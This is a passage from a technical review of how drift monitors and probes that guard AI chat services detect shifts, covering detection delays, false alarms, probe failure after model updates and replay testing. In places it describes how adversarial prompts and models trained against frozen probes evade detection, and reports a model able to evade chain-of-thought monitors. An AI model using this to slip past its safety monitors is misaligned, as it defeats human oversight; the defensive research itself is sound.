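| Adversarial suffixes | 36.5 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 27.7 |

The monitors took 70 to 86 items to detect paraphrases on the guard models and 28 to 35 on the encoders. This gap disappeared with adversarial suffixes, where DeBERTa had the longest delay. Across all classifiers and shifts, the average delay was 39.7 items with a window of 100 and 45.6 with a window of 200.

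### What the delay measures

A simple calculation explains most of these numbers. After k shifted prompts, their scores make up k/w of a window of w scores. If they don't overlap with ordinary scores, the KS statistic is about k/w. In a related test with windows of 100, Leong's threshold for DeBERTa was 0.29, which takes about 30 shifted prompts to reach. For Llama Guard with a window of 200, the threshold was 0.163, which takes about 33. Chance variation can trigger the alarm a few prompts earlier, but delays near 30 prompts are close to the shortest possible with this monitor.

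A longer delay means that the shifted scores overlap more with ordinary ones. Llama Guard's delay of 94 items suggests that it gave many of the Singlish prompts scores typical of harmless traffic. Some of the overlap arose because the model that rewrote the harmful prompts sometimes refused, and its refusals went into the streams as shifted prompts. A manual review found refusals in 14 to 20% of the paraphrases and 20 to 30% of the Singlish texts. In a small rerun, Leong removed the refusals he could identify among the paraphrases, and Llama Guard's delay fell only from 66.6 to 60.8 items. The refusals therefore explain little of the gap between guard models and encoders.

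The monitor therefore reacts fastest when the detector gives the new harmful prompts high scores, as a working detector should. Prompts optimised to look safe to a classifier mostly did not trigger that classifier's own monitor. A short delay in the table is partly evidence that the detector still detects the harm.

Leong also tested whether the spread of a classifier's ordinary scores could predict the delay. The correlation was 0.97 across the four classifiers but only 0.21 across six versions of the encoders. The high figure mostly reflected the difference between the two encoders and the two guard models. An operator therefore has to measure the delay and can't infer it from the spread of ordinary scores.

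### False alarms by classifier

Leong calibrated the threshold on 50 normal streams so that about 3% of such streams would raise a false alarm. The measured false-alarm rates on the control streams ranged from 2.0% to 9.5%. The share of streams that raised an alarm before their shift began is another estimate of the false-alarm rate.

| Classifier | Control streams with an alarm | Shifted streams with an alarm before the shift | Validated detections |
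|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.5% | 13.0% | 80.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 2.0% | 8.5% | 90.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 5.0% | 92.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 8.0% | 7.5% | 84.5% |
| All | 5.6% | 8.5% | 86.8% |

The false-alarm rates in the control column are probably too low. Every control stream held the same 500 prompts, which also made up one of the 50 calibration streams, so Leong partly tested the thresholds on the data he had used to set them. The prompts before each shift came from a separate pool. Text-Moderation's false-alarm rate was four times as high on those prompts, and it no longer had the fewest false alarms, so its 2.0% control rate is weak evidence of how it would behave on a live service.

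These percentages also come from very short streams. After the initial period without alarms, a monitor with a window of 100 had only 300 items per stream on which it could raise a false alarm, and one with a window of 200 had only 100 items. A rate of 8.5% over an average of 200 items is roughly one false alarm per 2,400 items, which would be about four a day on the example service with 10,000 messages a day. This estimate is rough because successive windows share most of their scores, but a threshold calibrated on streams of 500 items is clearly too low for a monitor that runs all year.

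### A change of composition

Leong's benchmark measures how fast a monitor detects a change in the mix of traffic, not a loss of accuracy, so an alarm would be just as likely if the classifiers caught every harmful prompt. On a service where 1% of messages are harmful, that share would never jump to nearly 100% overnight.

The long-context streams were also less harmful than intended. The texts were 2,152 to 6,098 characters long, but the software passed only the first 1,000 characters to the classifiers. For 200 of the 300 texts, the classifiers therefore received only harmless padding. The monitor still raised an alarm, after an average of 25 items with DeBERTa. The long-context delays mostly show that a KS monitor reacts quickly to a new format, whether or not the text is harmful.

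The public jailbreaks don't test change over time either. Leong calls this shift "temporal", but he inserted the prompts at a fixed point in the stream, and there is no evidence that they are newer than the classifiers' training data. The nine months of dated jailbreaks that Piet and colleagues assembled would have made a harder and more realistic test, in which the mix changed from week to week.

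Leong made nineteen corrections to an earlier public version of the study. One fixed how the software computed the KS statistic for tied scores, which occur constantly near zero. When he reran all 800 streams, the alarm moved in 92 of them, but validated detection only rose from 86.6% to 86.8%, so the main result doesn't depend on the bug. Some of his comparisons between monitors did change, as the next experiments show. He had preregistered 3,600 runs but carried out 800, with fewer window sizes and one statistic instead of two. He has published the code and results, but no independent group has replicated them.

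### When only a few messages change

Attackers rarely make up all of a service's traffic, so it is more useful to know how small a harmful share a monitor can detect. Leong simulated streams of 5,000 DeBERTa scores in which a constant share came from paraphrased harmful prompts. He set each monitor's threshold to give false alarms in about 5% of normal streams, then looked for the smallest harmful share that the monitor detected in at least 80% of runs.

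| Monitor | Smallest share detected | Delay at that share | Delay at a 12% share | False alarms in normal streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS, window of 100 | 20% | 365 items | 1,421 items, in 55% of runs | 8% |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5 | 4% | 931 items | 88 items | 6% |
| EWMA, λ = 0.05 | 4% | 917 items | 97 items | 4% |

The KS monitor does poorly here because it uses only the latest 100 scores. If 12% of them are harmful, the statistic is around 0.12, far below the threshold of about 0.29. It exceeds the threshold only when harmful prompts happen to cluster within those 100 scores. CUSUM and EWMA also keep evidence from earlier items. On the example service, 900 items is a little over two hours of traffic.

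CUSUM took ten times as long to detect the change when 4% of prompts were harmful as when 12% were, probably because of its allowance, k, which was set to 0.5 standard deviations. DeBERTa's ordinary scores have a standard deviation of 0.087. If harmful prompts score 0.9 higher, or about ten standard deviations, a 4% share raises the average by 0.4 standard deviations. That is less than the allowance, so the sum rises only when harmful prompts happen to arrive close together. A 12% share raises the average by 1.2 standard deviations, so the sum climbs steadily. The usual rule is to set k to half the shift, so 0.2 would suit a 4% share better.

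These results are the most encouraging in the study, but also among the least realistic. Leong drew the harmful scores from a normal distribution fitted to DeBERTa's results, cut off at 0 and 1, rather than using real ones. He started every monitor just as the harmful prompts began to arrive, and ran only 20 streams per share. He tested no share below 4%, so the smallest share that CUSUM and EWMA can detect could be lower. Even 4% is a large change for a service where 1% of messages are harmful, since adding it would roughly quintuple the harmful share. In the earlier example of a week when threats doubled, that share rose by only one percentage point.

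A separate test with measured scores gave broadly similar results for the KS monitor. Leong increased the share of paraphrased prompts gradually over 50 items. When the final share was 15%, the monitor detected the change in 33 to 57% of streams, depending on how he set the threshold. It detected the change in 67 to 87% of streams when the final share was 20%, and in all of them when it was 30%.

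### Comparing monitors on equal terms

The 20% limit applies to a KS test with small samples. Leong learned this from a comparison he later withdrew. With 30% of the traffic shifted, a betting test detected the shift in all 10 streams and the KS monitor in only 4, but the KS monitor had a reference of 100 scores, while the betting test used the average of 500. When both used the same 500 scores, the KS monitor detected the shift in all 10 streams and was faster, with an average delay of 71.5 items against 122.6. The larger reference had less random error, so the KS threshold could drop from 0.292 to 0.187.

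When the shift was abrupt and complete, KS with the larger reference took 27.5 items on average to detect it, and the betting test took 35.7. With larger samples, the threshold can fall much further. For a daily batch on the example service, it was about 0.0185, low enough to detect a 4% share of clearly harmful scores, but the operator has to wait a day for the batch to fill.

The betting test raised no false alarms in 40 normal streams, but with so few streams the true rate could be as high as 8.8%. In a larger simulation, the false alarm rate over 500 items was at most 0.8% when the test had the exact reference mean, and between 1.0% and 4.5% when it estimated the mean from 500 scores. Estimating the mean from 2,000 scores gave a rate between 0.2% and 2.2%.

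Leong also tried a scan martingale, which bets on how each new score ranks among the reference scores and keeps starting new bets as items arrive. It gave false alarms in at most 1% of normal streams for every classifier, without a separate threshold for each. But he created those streams by resampling the 500 reference scores, so they contained no new values. When 20% of traffic shifted in a simulation with Llama Guard, the scan martingale detected the shift in 13% of streams, compared with 97% for KS.

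Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the test on embeddings, detected the abrupt shift in all 120 streams. The delay was always 100 items because the test started at the shift and waited for a full window of 100 embeddings, so it can't be compared with the KS delays. On 120 normal windows, MMD gave five false alarms, three of them with Llama Guard. At that rate, the example service would get about four false alarms a day if it tested 100 separate windows a day.

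### Mixed harmless traffic

All the harmless prompts in the main benchmark came from one dataset, WildGuardMix. A real service also receives code, fiction and long conversations, and a classifier may score each of these differently even when none is harmful. Leong tested DeBERTa's KS monitor on 3,768 harmless prompts from five sources. With the original thresholds, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on a sample of the mixed prompts lowered it to 2.6%.

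On a live service the increase could be larger. DeBERTa had wrongly flagged 62% of the creative-writing prompts, and Leong removed every prompt with a score above 0.5 before the test. An operator can't remove such prompts, because telling them from harmful ones requires labels. Code made up about 2% of the mix instead of the planned 15%, so the experiment provides little evidence about a service for programmers.

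In two runs of the same experiment, CUSUM's false-alarm rate rose to 100% in one and only from 6.1% to 6.6% in the other. Leong could not reconcile the results and makes no claim about CUSUM on mixed traffic. CUSUM's sensitivity to an error in the reference mean could explain the 100% figure if the mixed prompts have a higher average score than the reference. Until someone repeats the experiment, CUSUM's advantage on small shares is established only for traffic that matches its reference.

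### Tests by other researchers

Other groups have tested drift monitors on moderation systems and elsewhere, but with designs so different that their numbers can't be pooled with Leong's.

Xin and colleagues ran the test closest to natural drift. They trained a small toxicity classifier on comments from Civil Comments, an archive of comments on news websites, and tested it on 6,500 later comments from 2017. The average score fell by 0.07 percentage points and the flag rate by 0.11, too little to trigger an alarm. A comparison of short character sequences in the texts gave a Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.08, also well below the alarm limit of 0.30. Yet the share of all comments that were toxic and missed by the classifier rose by 1.2 percentage points.

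Offsetting errors can produce this result. If both samples contained the same share of toxic comments, correct flags fell by 1.2 percentage points and false flags must have risen by about 1.1, leaving the flag rate nearly level. Better alarm thresholds would not have helped, because the change in the flag rate was well within chance variation. The classifier flagged roughly half the comments, and with 6,500 comments, chance alone typically moves the flag rate by about 0.6 points. The actual drop was 0.11 points, which gives a z-score near −0.2.

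The same researchers also trained a classifier on one collection of toxic comments and tested it on DynaHate, a collection of hate speech written to fool classifiers. The average score rose by 14 points and the flag rate by 17, and both triggered alarms. Misses also rose by 13 points, so the extra flags did not mean better protection. The text comparison came to 0.28 and narrowly failed to trigger an alarm. Xin and colleagues set all these limits by hand and compared one pair of samples per dataset, without any streams of normal traffic. Their study shows that score monitors can miss a real loss, but it doesn't report a false-alarm rate or a detection delay.

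Testing on the same prompts before and after a change avoids the benchmark's problem of confusing changes in composition with changes in accuracy. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) scored stored harmless prompts with a probe before and after replacing the language model it reads. They counted an update as damaging if the probe's false-positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half. A KS test on the scores detected more than 90% of the damaging updates, but it also raised an alarm on 46% of the others. This false-alarm rate is far higher than the one Leong reports, mainly because Shire and Kim counted alarms on updates that did little harm, whereas Leong counted alarms on streams with no change at all. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) also criticizes shift detectors in general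 for raising alarms on changes that do little harm.

Sandoval and Topcu's experiment on guard models is also closer to a live service than the 800 streams, because it added a category of harm to otherwise steady traffic. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* raises the error rate directly, by sending a question-answering model questions it can't answer from step 200 onward. Its monitor combines a few human labels with labels from a second model, and raises the alarm sooner when the second model is more accurate. An equivalent test of a safety classifier would keep the share of harmful prompts constant but switch to harmful prompts that the classifier misses more often.

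Tests outside moderation mainly show how much a monitor's results depend on the setting. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records with 14 columns. With 50 records a day, the population stability index (PSI) exceeded its customary limit of 0.2 on all 30 days, although nothing had changed. With 200 records a day it did so on 1.6 days on average, and with 300 or more it never did. For ten bins and 50 records, the formula for PSI under pure chance gives an average of about 0.18, so at least one of the 14 columns will nearly always exceed 0.2.

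The study's figures for the KS test are less convincing. Singh reports false alarms on at most 0.4 days in 30 at a 5% significance level, but a correctly calibrated test would average about 1.5 even with a single column. Singh also credits the Bonferroni correction with substantially reducing false alarms, yet the KS counts are the same with and without it. MMD almost never detected a shift in the column for a person's age, although it detected all of Leong's shifts in embeddings. The results differ because the two studies used different data, sizes of change and similarity measures.

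The effect of window size also depends on the setting. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) tested two drift-monitoring packages, Alibi-Detect and NannyML, on classifiers of aerial and satellite images. Larger windows generally detected more shifts, but the improvement varied a lot with the model and the method. In Leong's benchmark, the larger window was slower to detect the shift, because the shift was so large that a small window was enough.

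### What a deployer can reuse

Several of Leong's choices should work elsewhere, because they follow from the statistics and not from his particular prompts. The reference should contain at least several hundred scores, even if the window of recent scores is smaller. The operator should set thresholds separately for each classifier by replaying traffic with the same mix of products, languages and topics as the live service. A KS monitor also needs to run alongside a CUSUM or EWMA, since a small KS window can miss a persistent 10% share of harmful traffic for thousands of messages.

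The KS threshold of 0.29, the delay of 40 items and the false-alarm rate of 2% all depend on the classifier, the window, the length of the stream and the traffic, so they don't transfer to other services. The evidence is too limited even to rank the monitors for a particular service, especially since CUSUM's behaviour on mixed traffic is unresolved.

An operator can measure most of these numbers from stored scores. The operator can set thresholds on some weeks of traffic and count false alarms on separate test weeks, then mix scores of known harmful prompts into the test weeks at 1%, 2% and 5% and record how long each monitor takes to raise an alarm. Doing the same with harmless prompts from a product that is about to launch helps estimate how many alarms the launch will cause.

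Such a test still needs a lot of traffic to confirm a low false-alarm rate. If a monitor raises no alarms in four test weeks, its true rate could still be as high as one false alarm every ten days, at 95% confidence. Confirming a rate of no more than one a year would take about three years without a false alarm.

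## What happens when the model behind a detector changes?

A probe takes a chatbot's internal vectors as input, so replacing the chatbot changes the probe's input even when the words are the same. Classifiers built on another model's embeddings have the same weakness.

The simplest probe computes

score = w · x + b

where x is the vector, w holds one weight for each of its coordinates, and b is a constant. Training chooses w to suit the way one particular model arranges harmful and harmless texts. Suppose an update moves a text's vector from x to x + d. Its score then changes by w · d, which is zero if d is perpendicular to w, however long d is. If every text moves by the same d, all the scores rise or fall together. Harmful texts still score higher than harmless ones, but the old threshold is in the wrong place. The worst case is an update that moves each text differently, because that can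 scramble the order of the scores.

The production system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* depends on the particular model it guards, because its probe reads the internal state of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe in an earlier test read Claude Sonnet 4. For exchanges that the probe escalates, the final score weights the probe at 0.55 and a separate text classifier at 0.45. A new Claude model would change the probe's input but not the text classifier's. If the probe's scores fell as a result, fewer exchanges would reach the text classifier.

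Guard models read text, so they don't depend on the chatbot's internal state. However, an operator can damage a guard model by fine-tuning it. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* reports that fine-tuning on entirely benign data cut the refusal rate of one guard model, Granite Guardian, from 85% to zero.

### A simulated collapse

*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* tests a toxicity classifier on changed embeddings. The researchers used two Qwen language models to compute embeddings of 10,000 comments from Civil Comments, half of them toxic. They scaled each embedding to length 1 and trained a logistic regression, which turns the score above into a probability. Then they perturbed the test embeddings to imitate a model update and left the classifier unchanged.

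Detector performance was measured by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. AUC was between 0.85 and 0.90 before the perturbation and 0.4975 at a perturbation strength of σ = 0.028. It fell by less than 5% below σ = 0.01, so nearly all of the loss happened between σ = 0.01 and σ = 0.028.

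The classifier's average confidence, meaning the probability it gave to its own answer, fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. Of its wrong answers, 72% had a confidence above 0.8. Confidence stays high because logistic regression calculates it from the score's distance from zero, and random noise changes the sign of a score without reliably moving it closer to zero. For example, a toxic comment with a score of 2 is classified as toxic with a confidence of 0.88. If noise subtracts 5, the score becomes −3, and the classifier labels the comment harmless with a confidence of 0.95.

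The paper concludes that average confidence won't reliably reveal such a failure. That is true if someone only judges whether 0.73 looks acceptable, but a z-score monitor would compare it with the earlier average of 0.85. Confidence in a yes-or-no answer lies between 0.5 and 1, so its standard deviation can't exceed 0.25, and the standard error over 10,000 messages is at most 0.0025. A drop of 0.12 would be at least 48 standard errors, so the monitor would detect the change at once, although it wouldn't show how much accuracy had been lost.

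### How large is a drift of 0.02?

The abstract describes a perturbation of σ = 0.02 as about one degree of drift, which would mean that a barely visible change in the model can ruin a detector. One degree is right if 0.02 is the length of the whole displacement. But in the appendix's formula for random noise, σ is the standard deviation in each coordinate, and the embeddings have 896 of them. The typical length of the displacement is therefore

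0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60

For an embedding of length 1, that is an angle of about 31°. A typical coordinate of such an embedding is about 0.033, so the noise is 60% as large as the values it disturbs.

The researchers also moved all embeddings in one fixed direction and, separately, rotated them. Under the appendix's formulas, the same σ gives very different angles:

| σ | Random noise | Fixed direction | Rotation |
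|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 17° | 0.6° | 0.9° |
| 0.02 | 31° | 1.1° | 1.8° |
| 0.028 | 40° | 1.6° | 2.5° |
| 0.15 | 77° | 8.5° | 13.5° |

Yet the paper reports that all three kinds of drift lowered AUC to roughly 0.46 to 0.52 at maximum strength. The formula can't produce that drop for drift in a fixed direction. Adding the same vector to every embedding adds the same number to every score, so the order of the scores, and therefore AUC, stays the same apart from a tiny effect of rescaling the embeddings to length 1. Either the experiment used a different perturbation from the one in the appendix or something else went wrong.

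The experiment did not include any real model updates. According to the appendix, its perturbations may not resemble real updates, and the size of drift in production is unknown. The paper also claims that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, makes toxic text about 20% harder to separate from harmless text. But it compared a base model with 0.6 billion parameters to an instruction-tuned one with 4 billion, so the size difference could equally explain the result. The experiment does provide good evidence that heavy random noise breaks a linear classifier while leaving it fairly confident.

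### Probes on real updates

Real updates can rotate a model's internal space just as far with little effect on a probe's AUC. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested this with four base models and two successors of each, the developer's instruction-tuned version and a distilled version trained on reasoning written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The probes were trained on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts whose safe examples deliberately contain alarming words, as in a question about how to kill a Python process.

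Tsatsos measured the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one and found that distillation rotated it by 30° to 35°. The vectors of individual prompts turned by roughly 16° to 38°, about as much as in the simulation at σ = 0.02, and AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.010. Instruction tuning rotated the direction by 17° to 34°, and AUC changed by between −0.006 and +0.027. On a second set of prompts, which the probes had not been trained on, the AUC changes for all eight successors ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

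If rotation alone reduced the probe's performance, the probe should keep a fraction cos θ of the separation between the two classes, or 82% to 86% for the distilled models. It kept 88% to 98%, probably because part of the rotation was perpendicular to w and so couldn't affect the score. Tsatsos treats this as an exploratory finding from four models, but it is consistent with how the results differed from the simulation, where every text received its own random displacement.

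A larger study is less reassuring. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes for four tasks on two small language models, froze the probes, and applied twelve kinds of update to the models. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, lowered AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases. LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, did so in 43% of cases, and LoRA combined with quantisation did so in 54%. Retraining the probes on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the information was usually still in the models, but no longer where the frozen probes could detect it.

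The task mattered as much as the update. Probes for personal information had a large drop in 57% of cases, probes for harmful prompts in 36%, and probes that separated XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts in only 8%. Tsatsos's probes did this last task, so the two studies disagree less than their headline figures suggest. Duan also counted probes at six fixed depths of each model, while Tsatsos chose the layer that worked best on the training prompts. An operator would normally choose a good layer too, and so might see large drops less often than Duan did overall.

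An update can also make a model evade the probe, whether or not the developer intended it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that models trained against a frozen probe evaded it through a shift in their internal representations. When the researchers instead updated or retrained the probe throughout training, a linear probe could still detect the harmful signal. A developer who trains a model against a frozen probe should therefore not use that probe as a detector afterwards.

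Describing each text by its position relative to other texts can make a detector less dependent on a particular version of the model. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tests probes that use a prompt's angular distances from 315 fixed anchor prompts instead of its raw coordinates. These distances would stay the same if an update only rotated the model's representation space. Real updates also bend and stretch the space, so such a probe still needs testing after each update.

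Monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, also depend on the model. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well such monitoring works on GPT-6 Astra compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI added that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, a conclusion based largely on tests in which the model was told to try.

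### A good ranking with a bad threshold

AUC measures only the order of the scores, so it can't show whether the old threshold still works after a model update. Shire and Kim set a probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then tested the same probe and threshold on 16 public model updates. In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUC changed by at most 0.0058 across all 18 of their main tests. On the example service, which receives 9,900 harmless messages a day, the worst case would raise the number of false flags from 100 a day to about 1,500.

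The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine tests. Of the other nine, it at least doubled in two and fell by half or more in one. The two groups differed in both the kind of update and the input format, so the experiment can't show which kind of update is safer.

A rise this large can leave AUC unchanged. If harmless scores are normally distributed, a threshold that flags 1% of them lies 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. If an update then raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.03 above the new mean, and about 15% of harmless prompts exceed it. Users would soon complain. A fall of the same size would be harder to notice and more dangerous. If harmful scores have the same spread and the detector used to catch 90% of them, it would now catch about 49%, while false flags would almost disappear. Neither change would affect AUC, because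 every score moves by the same amount.

An operator can check the false-positive rate without labelling anything new. Shire and Kim rescored stored harmless prompts after each update, calculated the mean and standard deviation of the scores, and used these to estimate how many harmless prompts would exceed the threshold. In the first group of updates, across the layers they tested, this check flagged 92% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved, and it correctly cleared 90% of the rest. A rule based on AUC flagged 2% of the damaging cases. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which had raised an alarm on almost half the less damaging updates, tests for any change in the scores, while the estimate measures only how the change affects the number of harmless prompts above the threshold.

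The check uses only harmless prompts, so it measures false flags but not recall. In the example where scores fell, false flags would vanish, which would strongly suggest a problem. Measuring the lost recall would also require stored harmful prompts.

### Hosted services that change without notice

An operator who runs the chatbot knows when its model changes and can test the detector first, but a customer of a hosted classifier may not know that the classifier's model has changed.

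The best-documented case is Perspective API, whose retraining almost halved the number of prompts it rated toxic in one large collection. Pozzobon and colleagues found that about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, while 232 changed the other way. The retraining also affected published comparisons on HELM, a benchmark that ranks language models partly by how much toxic text they produce and that had been running for less than six months. When the researchers rescored HELM's stored outputs, the toxicity rate changed for 13 of the 37 models, and one model moved from 35th place to 23rd.

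Perspective's developers had a mailing group for announcements but said they couldn't notify users of every update. Hartmann and colleagues point out that customers also couldn't stay on an old version, and that the service published no log of changes. They accept that retraining was justified, because slurs and coded language change, but customers had no way to tell a change in the comments from a change in the model.

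Perspective's closure at the end of 2026 will be a much larger change, and Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to another service. A replacement will have its own definition of harm and its own scale, so a threshold of 0.8 chosen for Perspective won't carry over. Customers who want to compare the two on their own texts have to collect Perspective's scores before it closes. Anyone who misses the date can use the scores that Hartmann and colleagues have released for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, although those texts may not resemble the customer's traffic.

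### Replay sets and a paired test

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmarks keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. A replay set applies the same idea to a live detector. The operator stores a fixed collection of labelled items with their scores and decisions, then periodically sends them through the detector again. Because the inputs are identical, any difference in scores or decisions must come from the detector or the software around it. The items should pass through the whole live pipeline, including its length limits and default scores, or the replay would miss a fault like the token limit that made Leong's judges return empty replies.

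Suppose a replay set contains 400 harmful messages, and the provider retrains the detector. The invented results are:

| | Flagged after | Passed after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged before | 330 | 30 | 360 |
| Passed before | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 342 | 58 | 400 |

Recall on the set has fallen from 90% to 85.5%. The 358 messages with the same decision both times contain no information about the direction of the change, so McNemar's test uses only the 42 that switched. If the new version were neither better nor worse on messages like these, a switch in either direction would be equally likely, and

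z = (30 − 12) / √(30 + 12) ≈ 2.8

By an exact calculation, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 0.8% of the time. If the operator had tested each version on a different sample of 400 messages and got the same two recalls, z would be only about 1.9, because the samples could differ in difficulty. On live traffic, the same loss of recall would lower the example service's daily flags from 200 to about 196, a drop of a third of a standard error.

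Raw scores give more information than decisions. For each item, the operator subtracts the old score from the new one, then divides the mean difference by its standard error:

z = d̄ / (s / √n)

Here d̄ is the mean difference, s is the standard deviation of the differences, and n is the number of items. If 400 items show a mean rise of 0.01 and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.05, z is 4. The same rise between two separate samples of 400 messages each, with the example detector's ordinary standard deviation of 0.15, would give a z of 0.9.

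If a detector always returns the same score for the same input, a single different score proves that something changed, and neither test is needed. Operators use the tests to answer the more useful question of whether the change makes the detector stricter or looser on messages of this kind. Some detectors' scores vary between runs, for instance when a language model acts as a judge and samples its answers. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) examines whether small numerical differences in how a model runs also affect probe scores. An operator can measure variation between runs by replaying the set twice on a day when nothing has changed.

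For a hosted service without version numbers, the interval between replays limits how soon the customer can notice an update, so a very small daily replay makes sense. Roughly one in ten of the prompts that Pozzobon and colleagues rescored crossed the threshold, so a random 100 of them would almost certainly have included at least one that did. However, those prompts came from a collection with evenly spread scores, and ordinary traffic has far fewer items near the threshold. The daily set should include extra items from there, because they switch first. A larger set is needed only when the small one shows a difference.

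A lower false-positive rate takes more harmless messages to estimate. At a rate of 1%, a set of 1,000 harmless messages yields about ten flags, enough to notice a doubling. At 0.05%, the same set would usually yield none or one, so the operator would need many thousands of messages or would have to estimate the rate from the mean and spread of the scores.

### What a replay set cannot show

A replay set can reveal problems only with the kinds of input it contains. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text, and Hartmann and colleagues note that its documentation didn't mention this limit. A replay set of short comments would not have revealed it. Similarly, a replay set in English would not show that an update had worsened the detector's performance on Spanish text.

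Recall on the replay set can also differ from recall on live traffic. When Tsatsos chose thresholds that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another public collection, with no change to the model or the probe. A replay set is therefore much better for comparing two versions than for measuring how well either one protects users.

The labels can go out of date too. After a policy change, an old replay set measures agreement with the old rules until someone relabels it. And if the provider of a hosted model trains on what its customers send, a new version may do better on the replay items than on other inputs.

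A replay reruns the same traffic, so it can't detect a change in the traffic. In the test by Xin and colleagues, an unchanged classifier had more misses on later comments. Every replay would have returned exactly the old scores, so finding the extra misses required labels for the new comments.

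## Can a monitor tell lost protection from harmless change without labels?

A monitor generally can't tell lost protection from harmless change without labels, because a working detector and a failing one can produce the same flag rate and the same scores. Several methods estimate accuracy from unlabelled traffic, but each relies on an assumption about how the traffic changed. These assumptions tend to fail for rare harmful messages that the detector confidently scores as safe. Someone has to read a sample of the traffic to measure these misses, and the sample has to be large because they are rare.

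### One measurement, three unknowns

Every flag is either a harmful message the detector caught or a harmless one it flagged by mistake, so

flag rate = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

For the example service, the flag rate is 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.0111 = 0.020, or 200 flags in 10,000 messages. The operator sees only this total, which could stay the same even if the share of harmful messages, the detection rate and the false-positive rate all changed.

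In the CUSUM example, a fall in recall from 90% to 70% tripled the number of missed harmful messages from 10 to 30 a day, but the flag rate fell only from 2.0% to 1.8%, which was within the daily limits. The CUSUM did raise an alarm, but it would have responded the same way if recall had stayed at 90% and people had sent 78 harmful messages a day instead of 100.

People may also send more harmful messages once they find a wording that works. If recall is 70% and prevalence rises to

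(0.020 − 0.0111) / (0.70 − 0.0111) = 1.29%

the flag rate doesn't move at all. Each row of this table gives 200 flags a day with the same false-positive rate:

| Recall | Prevalence | Harmful messages flagged | Harmful messages missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.00% | 90 | 10 |
| 70% | 1.29% | 90 | 39 |
| 50% | 1.82% | 91 | 91 |
| 30% | 3.08% | 92 | 215 |

Reading the flagged messages wouldn't help either, because the harmful messages the classifier missed are among the 9,800 that passed. A reviewer who read all 200 flagged messages would find about 90 harmful ones in every row.

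The chart can also raise a false alarm while recall is still 90%. It did so in the week when threats doubled, and it would do so on a quiet day with 50 harmful messages, when the detector would flag about 156 messages in total, just below the lower limit of 158. In Leong's tests, more varied harmless traffic also caused false alarms.

A chart of the whole score distribution has the same weakness, because it also mixes harmful and harmless messages in proportions the operator doesn't know. A rise in low-scoring messages could come from ordinary conversation or from harmful messages in wording the detector doesn't recognise.

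### Why more data does not settle it

Collecting more unlabelled traffic doesn't let a monitor tell lost protection from harmless change. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that even perfect knowledge of the old labelled data and the exact distribution of the new texts isn't enough to work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on those texts. That also requires assumptions that determine P(y | x), the probability that each text is harmful. Someone who could calculate every classifier's accuracy could also pick the best classifier, so estimating accuracy in general is as hard as learning the correct labels.

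They illustrate the result with two assumptions that fit the same unlabelled data but give different error rates. The example service has the same problem on a day with 289 flags. Under label shift, recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, so prevalence must have doubled. Under covariate shift, each kind of message is as likely to be harmful as before. If the mix within the flagged and passed groups also stays the same, 45% of flagged messages and 0.1% of passed ones are still harmful. The third column assumes instead that recall has fallen to 50%.

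| | Label shift | Covariate shift | Recall has halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 200 | 140 | 364 |
| Missed | 20 | 10 | 182 |
| Recall | 90% | 93% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 1.1% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

The number of misses ranges from 10 to 182, and the flag count can't narrow it down.

The extreme case is concept drift, such as when a policy is rewritten. *Available Guardrails* (2026), a study of systems that abstain when unsure, points out that reweighting old data to match the new inputs can't correct for such a change, because the inputs haven't changed. In its experiments, monitoring detected only 11.3% of such shifts within 2,000 checks when their severity was 2.5%.

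### Estimating accuracy without labels

Each method below adds an assumption that makes the problem solvable. To test them on confident misses, suppose that 20 of the 100 harmful messages sent each day start using a new code word. The detector used to flag these messages, but now it scores them at 0.02. Recall falls to 70%, and the share of wrong decisions rises from 1.2% to 1.4%.

The simplest method assumes label shift. Lipton and colleagues use a classifier's old error rates to estimate the new prevalence. With two classes, their estimator is the flag-rate equation solved for prevalence:

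prevalence = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

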